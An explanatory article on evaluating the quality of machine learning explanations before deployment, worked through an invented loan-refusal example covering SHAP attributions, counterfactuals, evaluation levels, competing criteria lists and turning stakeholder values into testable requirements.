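# Assessing the quality of machine learning explanations before deployment

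## What explanations of machine learning systems are and when they are assessed

A machine learning model is a program that has learned from past data how to turn an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a score. An explanation of the model tells a person why it produced a particular output or how it behaves in general. For example, a bank may send a customer the main factors behind a loan refusal, and a hospital system may highlight the part of a scan that most influenced a diagnosis. Assessing explanations before deployment means checking, before the system goes into use, whether they are adequate, meaning good enough for a stated audience and purpose according to requirements set in advance.

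Many systems need no explanations, either because their mistakes have no serious consequences or because engineers have worked on the problem for so long that people trust the results. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the example of sorting mail by postal code. They argue that explanations are needed when nobody can fully specify what the system should do. For example, a lender can use a model to predict repayment but cannot fully specify what would make the resulting decisions fair. An explanation gives a person a chance to notice what the specification left out.

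The usefulness of an explanation depends on who receives it. The stakeholders, meaning everyone with an interest in the system, include its developer, the organisation that deploys it, the staff who use it, the people whom its outputs affect, and auditors and regulators. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes that an explanation should help affected people understand the decision, give them grounds for contesting it, and show them what would bring a better result next time. ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, an international technical specification on explainability, contrasts the developer, who can change the system and so wants to know about its inner workings, with a loan applicant, who wants to know about things they can understand and control. It allows an explanation for the applicant to favour comprehension over faithfulness,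 which is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. This is a large concession, so an assessor will want to know how much faithfulness the lender gave up.

### One refusal, three explanations

The following example uses an invented lender and invented figures. The lender's model gives each application a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that repayment is more likely, and the lender refuses anyone who scores below 0.50. The model is a large collection of decision trees, too complex for anyone to follow. It takes dozens of features, but to keep the arithmetic short, the example assumes that only two affect the score: whether the applicant has a low income (under £25,000 a year) and whether the applicant has missed a debt payment in the past twelve months. One applicant in three has a low income, one in four has missed a payment, and the two features are statistically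 independent.

| Invented scores | Missed payment | No missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Higher income | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The lender's staff do not have this table. They can only enter an application and see its score. One applicant, with a low income and a missed payment, scores 0.30 and is refused.

A feature attribution explains the refusal by assigning a number to each input feature's contribution to the output. Relative to an average score of 0.70, the low income contributes −0.15 and the missed payment −0.25. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have changed the output. In this case, the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had not missed the payment. A rule gives a condition under which the model always produces a certain result. Here, the model refuses all applicants who have both a low income and a recent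 missed payment.

All three explanations are true of this model, but they tell an applicant different things. The applicant could work out only from the rule that removing either problem would have been enough for approval. Only the attribution indicates how much each feature contributed. The counterfactual gives one change that would have led to approval but omits the other, a higher income.

Counterfactual explanations commonly share this omission. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant whom a lender refused at an income of £30,000 and would have accepted at £45,000, and they point out that any decision has many such counterfactuals. Their ideal counterfactual changes the input as little as possible, but they add that the smallest change may not be the most helpful, since some features are easier to change than others. The invented applicant cannot undo a missed payment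 and can only wait for it to drop out of the twelve-month window, while raising their income may be easier or harder, depending on the person. Wachter and colleagues therefore favour giving several varied counterfactuals. They also stress that a counterfactual describes the model, not causes in the world. If somebody trusts a person for being a Capricorn, a different birthday would have removed the trust, even though birthdays have nothing to do with honesty.

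### How SHAP arrives at its numbers

The attribution above comes from SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based this method on a formula from cooperative game theory that divides a payout among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payout is the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output.

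Write *v*(*S*) for the average score when the features in the set *S* have the applicant's values and all other features vary as they do in the data. With *F* as the set of all features, the attribution to feature *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the change in the average score when feature *i* joins the features already fixed. The fraction in front is a weight that averages this change over every order in which the features could join.

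Call the low income A and the missed payment B. The invented table supplies four averages. With nothing fixed, the average over all applicants is 0.70. With A alone fixed it is 0.60, because three low earners in four score 0.70 and the fourth scores 0.30. With B alone fixed it is 0.50, and with both fixed it is the applicant's own score, 0.30. Two features can join in two orders, so each weight is one half:

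$$\phi_A=\tfrac12(0.60-0.70)+\tfrac12(0.30-0.50)=-0.15$$

$$\phi_B=\tfrac12(0.50-0.70)+\tfrac12(0.30-0.60)=-0.25$$

The two attributions sum to −0.40, the drop from 0.70 to 0.30. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They add two more properties. The first is that an absent feature receives zero. The second, consistency, is that a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature contributions, only this formula has all three properties. LIME, an older and still popular method, also explains an output as such a sum, by fitting a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour around one input. It can violate local accuracy or consistency because its designers chose some of its settings by rule of thumb.

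The proof establishes how to divide the drop, but not how a person will interpret the result. In the example, A alone lowers the average by 0.10 and B alone by 0.20, while together they lower it by 0.40, so 0.10 of the drop comes from the combination. SHAP splits that amount equally between the two features, so its output doesn't show the combination's effect separately. An applicant might reasonably add the 0.15 for low income back to the score of 0.30, get 0.45, and conclude that a higher income would still have meant refusal. In fact, the score with a higher income would have been 0.60, and the application would have been approved.

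Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so software usually estimates the attributions, by sampling or by a weighted regression that Lundberg and Lee devised. A common shortcut assumes that the features are independent of one another, which is true of the invented applicants. But if low earners miss payments more often than others do, the shortcut's averages include combinations of features that few real applicants have.

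### Models that people can read, and models that they cannot

SHAP is a post hoc explanation: a separate method computes it after training, typically for a model that people cannot read directly. Some models can be read directly, and Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". For example, the lender could instead use a hypothetical scorecard that starts at 100 points, subtracts 30 for a low income and 40 for a missed payment, and leads to refusal below 50. Anyone could follow this scorecard, and it would refuse exactly the same people as the tree-based model.

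Readability is a matter of degree, though. ISO/IEC call a model intrinsically interpretable when it represents its decision process in an intelligible form, and they say that a structure of millions of parameters does not normally qualify, even if people can inspect it freely. A scorecard with four hundred lines would be a borderline case.

Lundberg and Lee give the usual reason for not insisting on readable models, which is that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often complex. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that a model must be less readable to be more accurate. Ward reports this view in *Interpretability evaluation*, guidance from the University of York on assuring autonomous systems, along with Rudin's main objection to post hoc methods, that they can misrepresent the original model for some kinds of input. The objection does not show that every post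 hoc explanation is wrong, but it means that a lender using the trees and SHAP must check that what people see is true of the model, as well as whether they understand and can use it. With the scorecard, the lender needs only the second check.

This check is more important because the ISO/IEC specification's definition of an explanation covers the expression of either a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, or a justification, which is enough to support the decision whether or not it played any part. A letter that cites the applicant's low savings could count as a justification under the lender's policy even if the model never used savings, but an applicant who wants to contest the refusal needs to know what caused it.

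### Explaining one decision or the whole model

Except for the rule, everything the refused applicant received was a local explanation, which concerns a single output. The rule holds for every applicant, so it is in effect a global explanation, which describes how the model behaves in general. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect people to want local explanations when they need a justification for a specific decision, such as a rejected loan, and global ones when they are looking for bias or seeking scientific understanding.

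Neither kind of explanation can replace the other. In the invented table, a missed payment lowers a low earner's score by 0.40 (from 0.70 to 0.30) but a higher earner's by only 0.20. An auditor looking for unfair treatment would want to know about this difference, and could not learn it from one customer's letter. A global summary can hide it too. Averaged over all applicants, a missed payment lowers the score by about 0.27, which is correct as an average but is not the drop for any individual applicant.

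### Three levels of evaluation

The lender could test whether any of these explanations is good enough. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the possible tests into three levels by who takes part and how realistic the task is, and researchers still use their scheme.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. A program scores the explanations with a formula that stands in for quality. The lender could take 10,000 past refusals, make the change that each counterfactual names, run the model again and count how often the refusal turns into an approval. This mostly takes computing time, and the lender can repeat the test whenever the model changes. A high count would show that the counterfactuals are true of the model, but not whether customers can understand or act on them. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level most appropriate where earlier tests with people have validated the type of explanation,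 and also where a method is immature or an experiment on people would be unethical. They worry about the choice of formula, because scoring short explanations higher, for example, makes sense only if people cope better with them.

Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often laypeople, a simplified task. In forward simulation, the lender could recruit two hundred members of the public, show them applications with the SHAP attributions, and ask them to predict whether the model approved or refused each one. In a variant, participants say what would have to change for the model to approve, which would expose the mistake about income described above. Laypeople are cheaper and easier to recruit than loan officers, and a simple task lets the experimenter control distractions. The result shows how well people in general understand a form of explanation, but it may not hold for a loan officer with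 a queue of files.

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes an online survey in which 148 people picked the best explanations of how a neural network had recognised animals in photographs. Even for this simple study, the organisers ran a pilot, which led them to choose ten familiar animals, and had to redraw the explanations in a single graphic style because the differing formats confused respondents. The winning method scored 1,045 points against 763 and 643 for its rivals, but the ranking depended on who answered. Respondents who had used explanation methods before preferred the winner more strongly, while those new to them preferred the runner-up. The survey also measured only what people liked, which is weak evidence that the winning explanations matched the network's workings any better.

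In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task. The lender's own loan officers would review past applications, some with explanations and some without, and the lender would compare how often they caught the model's errors in each case. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by human colleagues would have helped. They regard success at this level as strong evidence because the evaluation directly tests what the system is for. It is also the most expensive level, because it requires experts' time and careful experimental design. Lending is especially difficult to test because nobody knows whether the past applicants it refused would have repaid, so the organisers must either use only loans that were granted or deliberately plant errors in the files.

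Doshi-Velez and Kim want the levels to inform one another, with researchers using findings from real tasks to choose which simplified tasks and formulas are worth using. Computed measures, the cheapest kind of evaluation, dominate the research literature, according to Stefanowski, who cites one review of 381 papers on explainable AI in which only 5% focused explicitly on evaluating the methods in any depth. A lender that picks a well-known method therefore cannot assume that somebody has already tested it on people like its customers. Doshi-Velez and Kim's advice to researchers, that the type of evaluation should match the claim, also applies to lenders. A lender can check by computer whether its counterfactuals are correct, but it has to run tests with its officers to show that they decide better with the explanations.

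### Where the assessment falls in a system's development

ISO/IEC divide the life of an AI system into inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement. They place the "evaluation of the explainability component" (the part of the system that provides explanations) under verification and validation. Verification means checking whether developers built the system to its specification, and validation means checking whether it meets the needs of the people it is for. Explanations are thus assessed after the model is finished and before anyone depends on it. TS 6254 is guidance and does not set the legal requirements for release.

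This stage is harder for AI systems than for ordinary software. BSI, the British standards body, says on a page about a standards project that conventional verification and validation methods cannot simply be applied to AI systems, because these systems model decisions involving many features and large amounts of data. Explanations add a further difficulty because they depend on the model. If the developer retrains the model after the evaluation, the explanations that people tested belong to a different model.

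The lender can still learn a good deal at this point. It can run the model and the explanation software as often as it likes on applications it chooses, including rare combinations of inputs that might not turn up for months in ordinary business. It can measure whether the explanations match the model and whether they remain stable when an input changes slightly. It can also watch recruited customers and its own officers use the explanations.

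But the people in such a test know they are in one. A loan officer who reads every explanation carefully during a two-hour session may stop reading them by the third month of full workloads, and a volunteer who imagines being refused a loan has less at stake than a family that needs the money. In its AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cautions that risks measured in controlled settings such as laboratories may differ from those that emerge in operation. NIST's recommended actions, as summarised in EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, include testing a system before deployment in conditions close to those expected in use and recording how the test setting differs from the real one. This record takes little effort to keep and lets later readers judge how far to trust the results.

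Tests run before deployment cannot cover changes that happen afterwards. NIST (2026) gives the need to track unforeseen outputs and drift, the gradual change in a system's data or behaviour, as reasons to monitor AI systems after deployment. Stefanowski warns that explanation methods designed for a fixed model can give outdated or misleading results once the data and the model change. Suppose the invented lender tells the refused applicant in January that a clean payment record would have led to approval. The applicant pays every bill on time and applies again the next January. By then the lender has retrained its model on a bad year for defaults, and a low earner with a clean record scores 0.45. The explanation was correct when the applicant received it, and it would have passed any test that the lender ran before release.

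## What makes an explanation adequate: the criteria in use

Whether an explanation is adequate depends on who it is for and what they need it for. The invented lender's developers may need only the two SHAP attributions to check their model, but those numbers are of little use to the refused applicant, who wants to know how to get a loan next time.

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) describes how explanations serve stakeholders. A method such as SHAP supplies information that helps a stakeholder understand the system. This understanding helps satisfy the stakeholder's desiderata, which are their interests, goals, expectations, needs and demands. Context influences how well the information leads to understanding and how far that understanding satisfies the desiderata.

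An assessor can use this chain to find where an explanation fails. Suppose applicants in a trial cannot say what would have changed the lender's decision. The information may be wrong because the software estimated the attributions badly, or the applicants may not have understood a letter full of decimals. If they understood the letter but cannot contest the refusal because the lender has no complaints procedure, better wording will not help.

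Langer and colleagues argue that the other benefits of explanations depend on understanding, whereas other researchers sometimes seem to treat understanding as just one benefit among several. They also distinguish two sides of a desideratum. For fairness, the substantial side is that the system is fair, and the epistemic side is that people can tell whether it is. Understanding affects the epistemic side directly but only makes the substantial side possible, since somebody still has to correct an unfair model.

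Langer and colleagues reviewed more than 100 publications and identified 29 desiderata, which they assigned to users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. For example, developers want to find bugs, deployers want to comply with the law, and affected parties and regulators want fairness. Most of the publications only assert that explanations help satisfy these desiderata, and few tested whether they do. Where a publication did not say who holds a desideratum, Langer and colleagues mostly relied on common sense to assign it. A lender could start from their list but would still have to ask its own customers and staff what they want.

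### Why no single score settles quality

The case for judging explanations relative to an audience and a purpose has three premises:

1. An explanation is good to the extent that it serves the purpose for which somebody wants it.
2. Different stakeholders have different purposes.
3. A feature that serves one purpose can get in the way of another.

Therefore, no single score, calculated the same way for everyone, can determine how good an explanation is. The argument needs the third premise because, without it, one explanation might serve every purpose best, and a single score could then identify it.

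*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes several conflicts between criteria. An explanation that covers everything a model does will not be short, and one that tells people something new may not fit what they already believe. Stability can also conflict with faithfulness when small changes in the input sharply change the model's output. The invented model's score jumps at an income of £25,000, so among applicants with a missed payment, someone who earns £24,999 scores 0.30 and someone who earns £25,001 scores 0.60. Faithful explanations for these two people have to be very different. A method that smoothed over the jump would seem more stable but would be less faithful to the model.

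The first premise needs a limit, because an explanation can serve a purpose it shouldn't. Langer and colleagues list acceptance of the system among the aims of deployers and regulators, and a lender could increase acceptance by giving applicants a reassuring but false explanation. Requiring a stated audience solves part of this problem. If the letter is for applicants, the assessor has to judge it by their purposes, and few applicants want a false reason that discourages them from objecting.

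### Faithfulness is necessary but not sufficient

Some researchers object that every explanation, whatever its audience, must be faithful, meaning true of the model it explains. Krutský, Němeček and colleagues (2025), in *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, call an unfaithful explanation "useless at best, and possibly harmful". Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of computed metrics, treat faithfulness as the foundation of all evaluation, because without it an explanation could be completely arbitrary. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, report that participants at a Dagstuhl research seminar in Germany wanted technical checks of faithfulness and stability before any user study.

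The objection is largely right, but it does not justify relying on a single score. If faithfulness is necessary, a low faithfulness score can rule an explanation out, but a high one cannot show that the explanation is adequate. Three possible replies to the refused applicant illustrate the difference.

The lender could send a printout of the entire model, which would be as faithful as an explanation can be. For a neural network, the printout would list every weight, and for the lender's decision trees, every split and every value. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, places such full disclosure at one extreme of completeness. The applicant could not read the printout, but an auditor with a computer could run thousands of test applications through the printed model, so it might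 be adequate for an audit.

The lender could instead blame the applicant's low savings, which the invented model does not use. This reason is short and fits what most people believe about lending, so applicants in a survey might prefer it to the true one. But if the applicant saves for six months and applies again, with the same income and the missed payment still on record, the score will still be 0.30.

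Asking people whether the letter looks reasonable would not have exposed the false reason. Nauta and colleagues point out that an odd-looking explanation may come from a flawed model or a flawed explanation method, and nobody can tell which by looking at it. Dembinsky and colleagues consider the four combinations of a sound or flawed model with a sound or flawed method, and find that judging by appearances leads to the right conclusion in only one. If the lender's model refused people for a bad reason, a faithful explanation would look wrong, and the lender might dismiss it as a software fault.

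A third possible reply is "Your score was below the cut-off." This is true, short, and easy to produce and understand. But it is useless to the applicant, who already knew about the refusal and still cannot tell whether income, payment history or something else caused it. It might be adequate for a complaints handler who only needs to know whether the model refused the application or a clerk rejected it by mistake.

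It is harder to say how faithful an explanation needs to be. One expert whom Liao and colleagues surveyed commented that leaving out some details may help people who are new to a system. Nauta and colleagues distinguish correctness ("nothing but the truth") from completeness ("the whole truth"). The expert was willing to accept a less complete explanation, which is a smaller concession than accepting a false one.

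Dembinsky and colleagues merge correctness and completeness into one criterion, arguing that an explanation with important factors missing misrepresents the model. They have a point. A letter that mentions only the missed payment contains nothing false, but it may lead the applicant to think that a higher income would not have helped. A lender still has reason to record the two separately, because it can repair an omission by adding a sentence, whereas a false reason means that something is wrong with the method.

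According to Stumpf and colleagues, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI presented a different view at the Dagstuhl seminar. He treats an explanation as an argument that a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect how the system reached it. His group does ask the language model about the facts and inferences in the argument, to check that its answers support them. Such an argument may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether an answer is correct, but not for the refused applicant.

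### Four lists of criteria

Nauta and colleagues drew twelve properties of a good explanation from the literature and called them the Co-12 because every name begins with "Co". Six concern the explanation's content, three its presentation and three its user. In *How should AI decisions be explained?*, Fresz and colleagues (2024) added five properties derived from European law and concluded that each field of law calls for different properties.

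Krutský and colleagues condensed these seventeen properties into six, to help people choose explanation methods for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. Dembinsky and colleagues arrived at seven by collecting metrics from 362 publications, grouping them into 41 families, and comparing the criteria in earlier frameworks. In the table below, the first twelve properties come from Nauta and colleagues and the last five from Fresz and colleagues.

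| Property | Question it asks | Place among the six of Krutský and colleagues | Place among the seven of Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is the explanation true of the model? | Faithfulness | Fidelity |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? | Faithfulness | Fidelity |
| Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? | Robustness | Consistency |
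| Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? | Robustness | Continuity |
| Contrastivity | Does it answer "why not?" or "what if?" | Actionability | Plausibility |
| Covariate complexity | Does it use features and relations that people understand? | Intuitiveness | Parsimony |
| Compactness | Is it short enough? | Intuitiveness | Parsimony |
| Composition | Do its format and structure make it clear? | Intuitiveness | Left out |
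| Confidence | Does it say how certain the output or the explanation is? | Faithfulness | Left out |
| Context | Does it fit the user's needs and expertise? | Left to the choice of audience | Mostly plausibility |
| Coherence | Does it agree with what people already know? | Verifiability | Plausibility |
| Controllability | Can the user interact with it or correct it? | Actionability | Left out |
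| Consilience | Should several explanation methods be used together? | Left out | No counterpart |
| Computations | Can the system produce it in a practical time? | Scalability | Efficiency |
| Coverage | Does it explain one decision or the whole model? | Left out | No counterpart |
| Counterability | Can people object to it through some process? | Left out | No counterpart |
| Constancy | Can the organisation store it? | Left out | No counterpart |

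The table omits Dembinsky and colleagues' seventh criterion, coverage, because it matches none of the seventeen properties. They use the word to mean that the method produces an explanation for every input, whereas Fresz and colleagues use it for the difference between local and global explanations.

The lists differ mainly because they serve different purposes. Dembinsky and colleagues wanted criteria that a program can check without human participants, so they left out composition, controllability and the part of context that concerns the needs of specific users. All three help to connect an explanation to its audience. The letter about the cut-off shows the risk of leaving them out. It would do well on parsimony, plausibility, coverage, continuity, consistency and efficiency, and it fails only on the completeness half of fidelity. A lender that measured fidelity by correctness alone would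 find no fault with it.

Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a worthless explanation can easily satisfy a single criterion. A heatmap that highlights the entire image leaves out nothing relevant, and an explanation that names the same concept for every input is perfectly stable and very short. They therefore want evaluators to consider the criteria together, in a rough order of priority that may change with the application: fidelity first, then consistency and continuity, then parsimony and plausibility, with coverage and efficiency as a bonus.

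Krutský and colleagues had other reasons for their omissions. They left out consilience and counterability because these are features of the whole system, and constancy because a computer can store any explanation it produces. Both reasons make sense for someone choosing between explanation methods, but a lender assessing its whole service should include all three properties. The lender may not save its explanations, even though its software can, and after retraining its model it may be unable to reproduce an explanation that a customer is disputing.

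Researchers disagree about what consistency requires. For methods that look only at inputs and outputs, Nauta and colleagues require that two models with the same outputs for all inputs receive the same explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues reject this because two models can make the same predictions for different reasons. In the earlier invented example, the lender's decision trees and the scorecard approve and refuse exactly the same people. An applicant who asks what would have changed the decision should get the same answer for both models, which is a clean payment record or a higher income. A developer who asks how the scores arise should get different answers, because the scorecard always subtracts 40 points for a missed payment, while in the trees the drop depends on income. Which side is right seems to depend on what the explanation is for.

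Researchers have seldom used the full range of criteria. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. In a third of them, the only evidence was a few individual examples. About 58% included a quantitative evaluation and 22% a study with people, and fewer than a quarter of those studies involved experts in the field of application. Most of the papers with quantitative results covered only one or two of the twelve properties. Coherence, which is agreement with human expectations, was among the most common, although the savings letter would also meet that criterion.

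The Co-12 list remains in use. *EXCODER* (2026), a study of models that classify time series, uses five of its criteria: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity and coherence. Programs can compute measures for all five.

### Why there are so many criteria

These four lists are a small sample. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth presented preliminary results from a systematic review in which he found nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications. According to a summary by Stumpf and colleagues, he attributes much of the duplication to terminology, since researchers use different names for the same property, names that overlap, or names with no clear meaning. Correctness, faithfulness and fidelity are one example, while coverage is a single name with two meanings. Agreeing on a word would not be enough, because researchers also define and compute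 fidelity differently for different kinds of data, models and explanations.

Speith also recommends specifying whether people are supposed to understand the explanation, the output or the model. A refused applicant who can repeat that the missed payment contributed −0.25 has understood the explanation. To show an understanding of the output, the applicant would have to say that a clean record would have led to approval. Predicting that someone with a higher income and a missed payment would be approved requires some understanding of the model. If a study reports only that "understanding improved", it could mean any of these.

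The seminar's participants complained that an existing set of criteria was too technical and named others that it omitted or defined badly, including calibrated trust, cognitive load, user satisfaction and how well people and AI systems perform together. Most of these are effects on people, which come later in the chain that Langer and colleagues describe than properties of the explanation itself, such as compactness. A lender needs to know about both, but if it adds them up in one checklist, it may credit a short letter twice, once for its length and again for taking little effort to read.

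### How importance changes with use

Liao and colleagues tested whether the importance people give to each criterion depends on the situation. They took twelve criteria from the literature. Some match those of Nauta and colleagues, but others do not, such as translucence, which means that an explanation makes its limitations clear. They defined six contexts of use: improving a model, assessing what it can do, supporting decisions, adjusting a system, learning about a subject and auditing a model.

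The first survey had 35 respondents, nearly all of whom called themselves knowledgeable or very knowledgeable about explainable AI. Each read about one of five applications, such as evaluating loans or diagnosing patients, and rated the importance of every criterion in each context on a five-point scale. In the second survey, 32 online workers with investing experience did the same for an investment assistant. They first completed tasks that taught them the criteria. They did not rate the criteria in the context of improving a model, because most such workers have no experience of it.

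The experts' ratings of the criteria varied with the context (p = 0.038). They did not vary significantly with the application, which suggests that the purpose of an explanation matters more than the industry. But each application had only about seven experts, so the survey could easily have missed differences, such as those between lending and medicine. The table below gives some of the average ratings from both groups combined.

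| Criterion | Assessing capability | Supporting decisions | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Completeness | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Communicating uncertainty | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Translucence | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.36 |

Completeness scores almost a full point higher for auditing than for supporting decisions, while comprehensibility scores about half a point lower. This supports the premise that stakeholders with different purposes need different things from an explanation. The scores also give some support to researchers who consider faithfulness necessary everywhere, since it never falls below 4 and has the highest average across all contexts, 4.31. For assessing capability, however, three other criteria rank above it, and Liao and colleagues conclude that people will give up some faithfulness there for an explanation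 they can grasp quickly.

Experts and ordinary users sometimes disagreed. For assessing capability, users rated personalisation 4.28, tied for their highest rating, while experts rated it 3.63. For supporting decisions, experts rated the ability to ask follow-up questions 4.29, while users rated it 3.81. A lender that lets its data scientists choose the criteria for customers' letters may therefore end up with criteria that don't match what customers value.

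The ratings also don't match what researchers measure. Coherence, a popular criterion in the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, had the third-lowest rating overall, at 3.46. Translucence and communicating uncertainty both averaged at least 4.20, but Nauta and colleagues found only two papers that checked by computation whether the uncertainty information in explanations was accurate, and none of the four lists has a separate criterion for translucence.

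The survey collected 67 people's opinions about imagined situations, and Liao and colleagues warn that actual behaviour may differ. None of the six contexts closely matches the situation of a refused applicant who is deciding whether to complain. The survey is better evidence that the importance of the criteria varies than of how much weight a lender should give each one.

Liao and colleagues nevertheless suggest using the ratings as weights. An evaluator would score a method on all twelve criteria, multiply each score by the criterion's importance in the intended context and add up the results. This would produce one score per context, which is consistent with the argument about purposes, but faithfulness would carry only about 9% of the total weight under their ratings for supporting decisions. An entirely false explanation that was perfect on the other eleven criteria would therefore score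 about 91 out of 100. To prevent this, a lender would have to set a minimum faithfulness score that strengths on other criteria could not offset.

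## Turning stakeholder values into requirements and acceptance thresholds

To set a minimum score for faithfulness or any other criterion, a lender has to find out what the people involved want the explanations to protect, then turn their answers into tests that an explanation can pass or fail. It cannot work out the minimum from the model.

### Values, preferences and requirements

A value, such as autonomy, fairness or privacy, is something people consider worth protecting or promoting and can defend with reasons others might accept. A preference is what someone would choose. An applicant who prefers letters to emails doesn't need to justify it. A requirement is a condition on the system that is precise enough to check.

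The same remark can express a preference or a value. A loan applicant who tells an interviewer "I want to know what went wrong" may just like detailed letters, or may believe that lenders owe people a reason for refusing them. The interviewer has to ask why the applicant wants to know, because the lender can reasonably weigh a liking for detail against the cost of producing it, but needs a better argument than cost to override a belief about what it owes people. In either case, turning the remark into a requirement means specifying what the applicant must know and how the lender would check that they know it.

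### Why judging an explanation involves values

Kasirzadeh (2021) argues in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* that assessors need to consider values as well as whether an explanation is true and whether people understand it. Before a model can produce any output, its developers decide which features represent a person, how to measure those features, whose past data to use and which errors to penalise most. These choices rest on value judgements and help determine the output, so a full explanation of the output should include them. Assessing whether the explanation is acceptable therefore includes assessing whether those value judgements were acceptable.

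Kasirzadeh gives the example of Nora, a competent candidate whom a hiring algorithm rejects because she is a woman. That explanation is true, and Nora understands it, but Kasirzadeh denies that it is a good one, because the system should never have used gender.

Arguably, the explanation did its job and the fault lies in the decision. An auditor looking for discrimination would find the explanation very useful. In the terms of the ISO/IEC specification, Nora received an accurate rationale but no justification. If assessors marked explanations down for revealing bad reasons, developers could improve their marks by hiding those reasons. An assessor should therefore record "the explanation is faithful" and "the model is unfair" as separate findings.

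This reply does not answer the part of Kasirzadeh's argument about inductive risk, which is the risk of being wrong when accepting a claim on inconclusive evidence. Whoever accepts the claim has to decide how much error to tolerate and which kind of error is worse. Kasirzadeh applies this to deciding when an explanation is sufficient. If the invented lender approves a poor explanation, applicants may spend months fixing the wrong problem, and if it rejects a good one, they wait longer for a useful explanation. Whenever the lender sets a threshold, it takes a position on which of these mistakes is worse, even if nobody discusses the choice.

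### From a value to a test

*Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) uses a diagram called a values hierarchy to turn a value into testable requirements. The value is at the top. Below it are norms, which are properties or capabilities the technology should have to support the value. Below each norm are the requirements that implement it. In the paper's example, stakeholders take privacy to mean that people consent to the use of their data, that the data stay confidential and that people can have them erased. The norm of consent then becomes the requirement that people must actively opt in.

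Each lower element exists "for the sake of" the one above it. It may be a means to the higher element, a goal that contributes to it, a condition that makes it possible, or the removal of an obstacle to it. The step from a higher element to a lower one is not a logical deduction. For example, privacy does not entail a right to erasure, and stakeholders in another setting might interpret privacy differently. Writing the steps down lets people who disagree see which step they disagree about.

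The table below shows a chain for the invented lender, with an objection that someone might raise at each level.

| Level | Loan example (invented) | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The applicant's autonomy, meaning control over their own plans | Applicants may care more about fair treatment |
| Norm | A refused applicant can tell what would change the decision | This is little help if the applicant cannot make the change |
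| Requirement | At least 80% of test applicants name a change that does reverse the refusal | One person in five may still be left without a correct answer |

To test the requirement, the lender could give 200 people a refusal letter addressed to an imaginary applicant and ask each to name one change that would lead to approval. It would then make that change in the application and rerun the model. "Have no missed payments" would count as correct. "Earn more" would count only if the participant named an amount that raised the income to £25,000. "Save more" would count as wrong, and the letter that falsely blamed low savings would fail the test.

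The lender needs a reason for choosing 80%. Suppose 60,000 people apply each year. One in twelve has both a low income and a missed payment, so the lender refuses 5,000. If exactly 80% of those refused can name a change that works, 1,000 people a year cannot. The lender and the applicants it consults may decide that 1,000 is too many, but they cannot demand 100%, because some people will misread the letter however it is written.

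The lender also has to allow for guessing, since many people would suspect a missed payment without any explanation. If 75% of participants who saw only the refusal named a change that worked, a result of 80% among those who read the letter would be weak evidence that the letter helped. The lender therefore needs a comparison group and could also require a minimum improvement over it. If 160 of the 200 participants succeed, chance variation means that the true rate among all such readers could plausibly be anywhere between about 74% and 86%. To be reasonably confident that the true rate is at least 80%, the lender would need about 170 successes.

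A project's reasons for wanting explanations affect which requirements it needs. Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from the University of York, contrasts a project that must explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons with one that cannot permit an accident and so needs people to predict the model's behaviour. A requirement written for one of these projects could be useless to the other. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) provides a scoresheet, based on the needs of several kinds of stakeholders, that a team can use to specify explainability requirements or to assess a particular application. Using it for both would make it harder for the team to change the criteria after seeing the results.

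### How to find out what people value

If the lender's managers filled in a values hierarchy on their own, they would be guessing at what applicants value. Aizenberg and van den Hoven draw on value-sensitive design, in which designers consider human values throughout the design of a technology. Designers identify the stakeholders and values (conceptual work), research what those people need (empirical work), and develop solutions (technical work). They go back and forth between these activities because people may notice a conflict only when they see a prototype.

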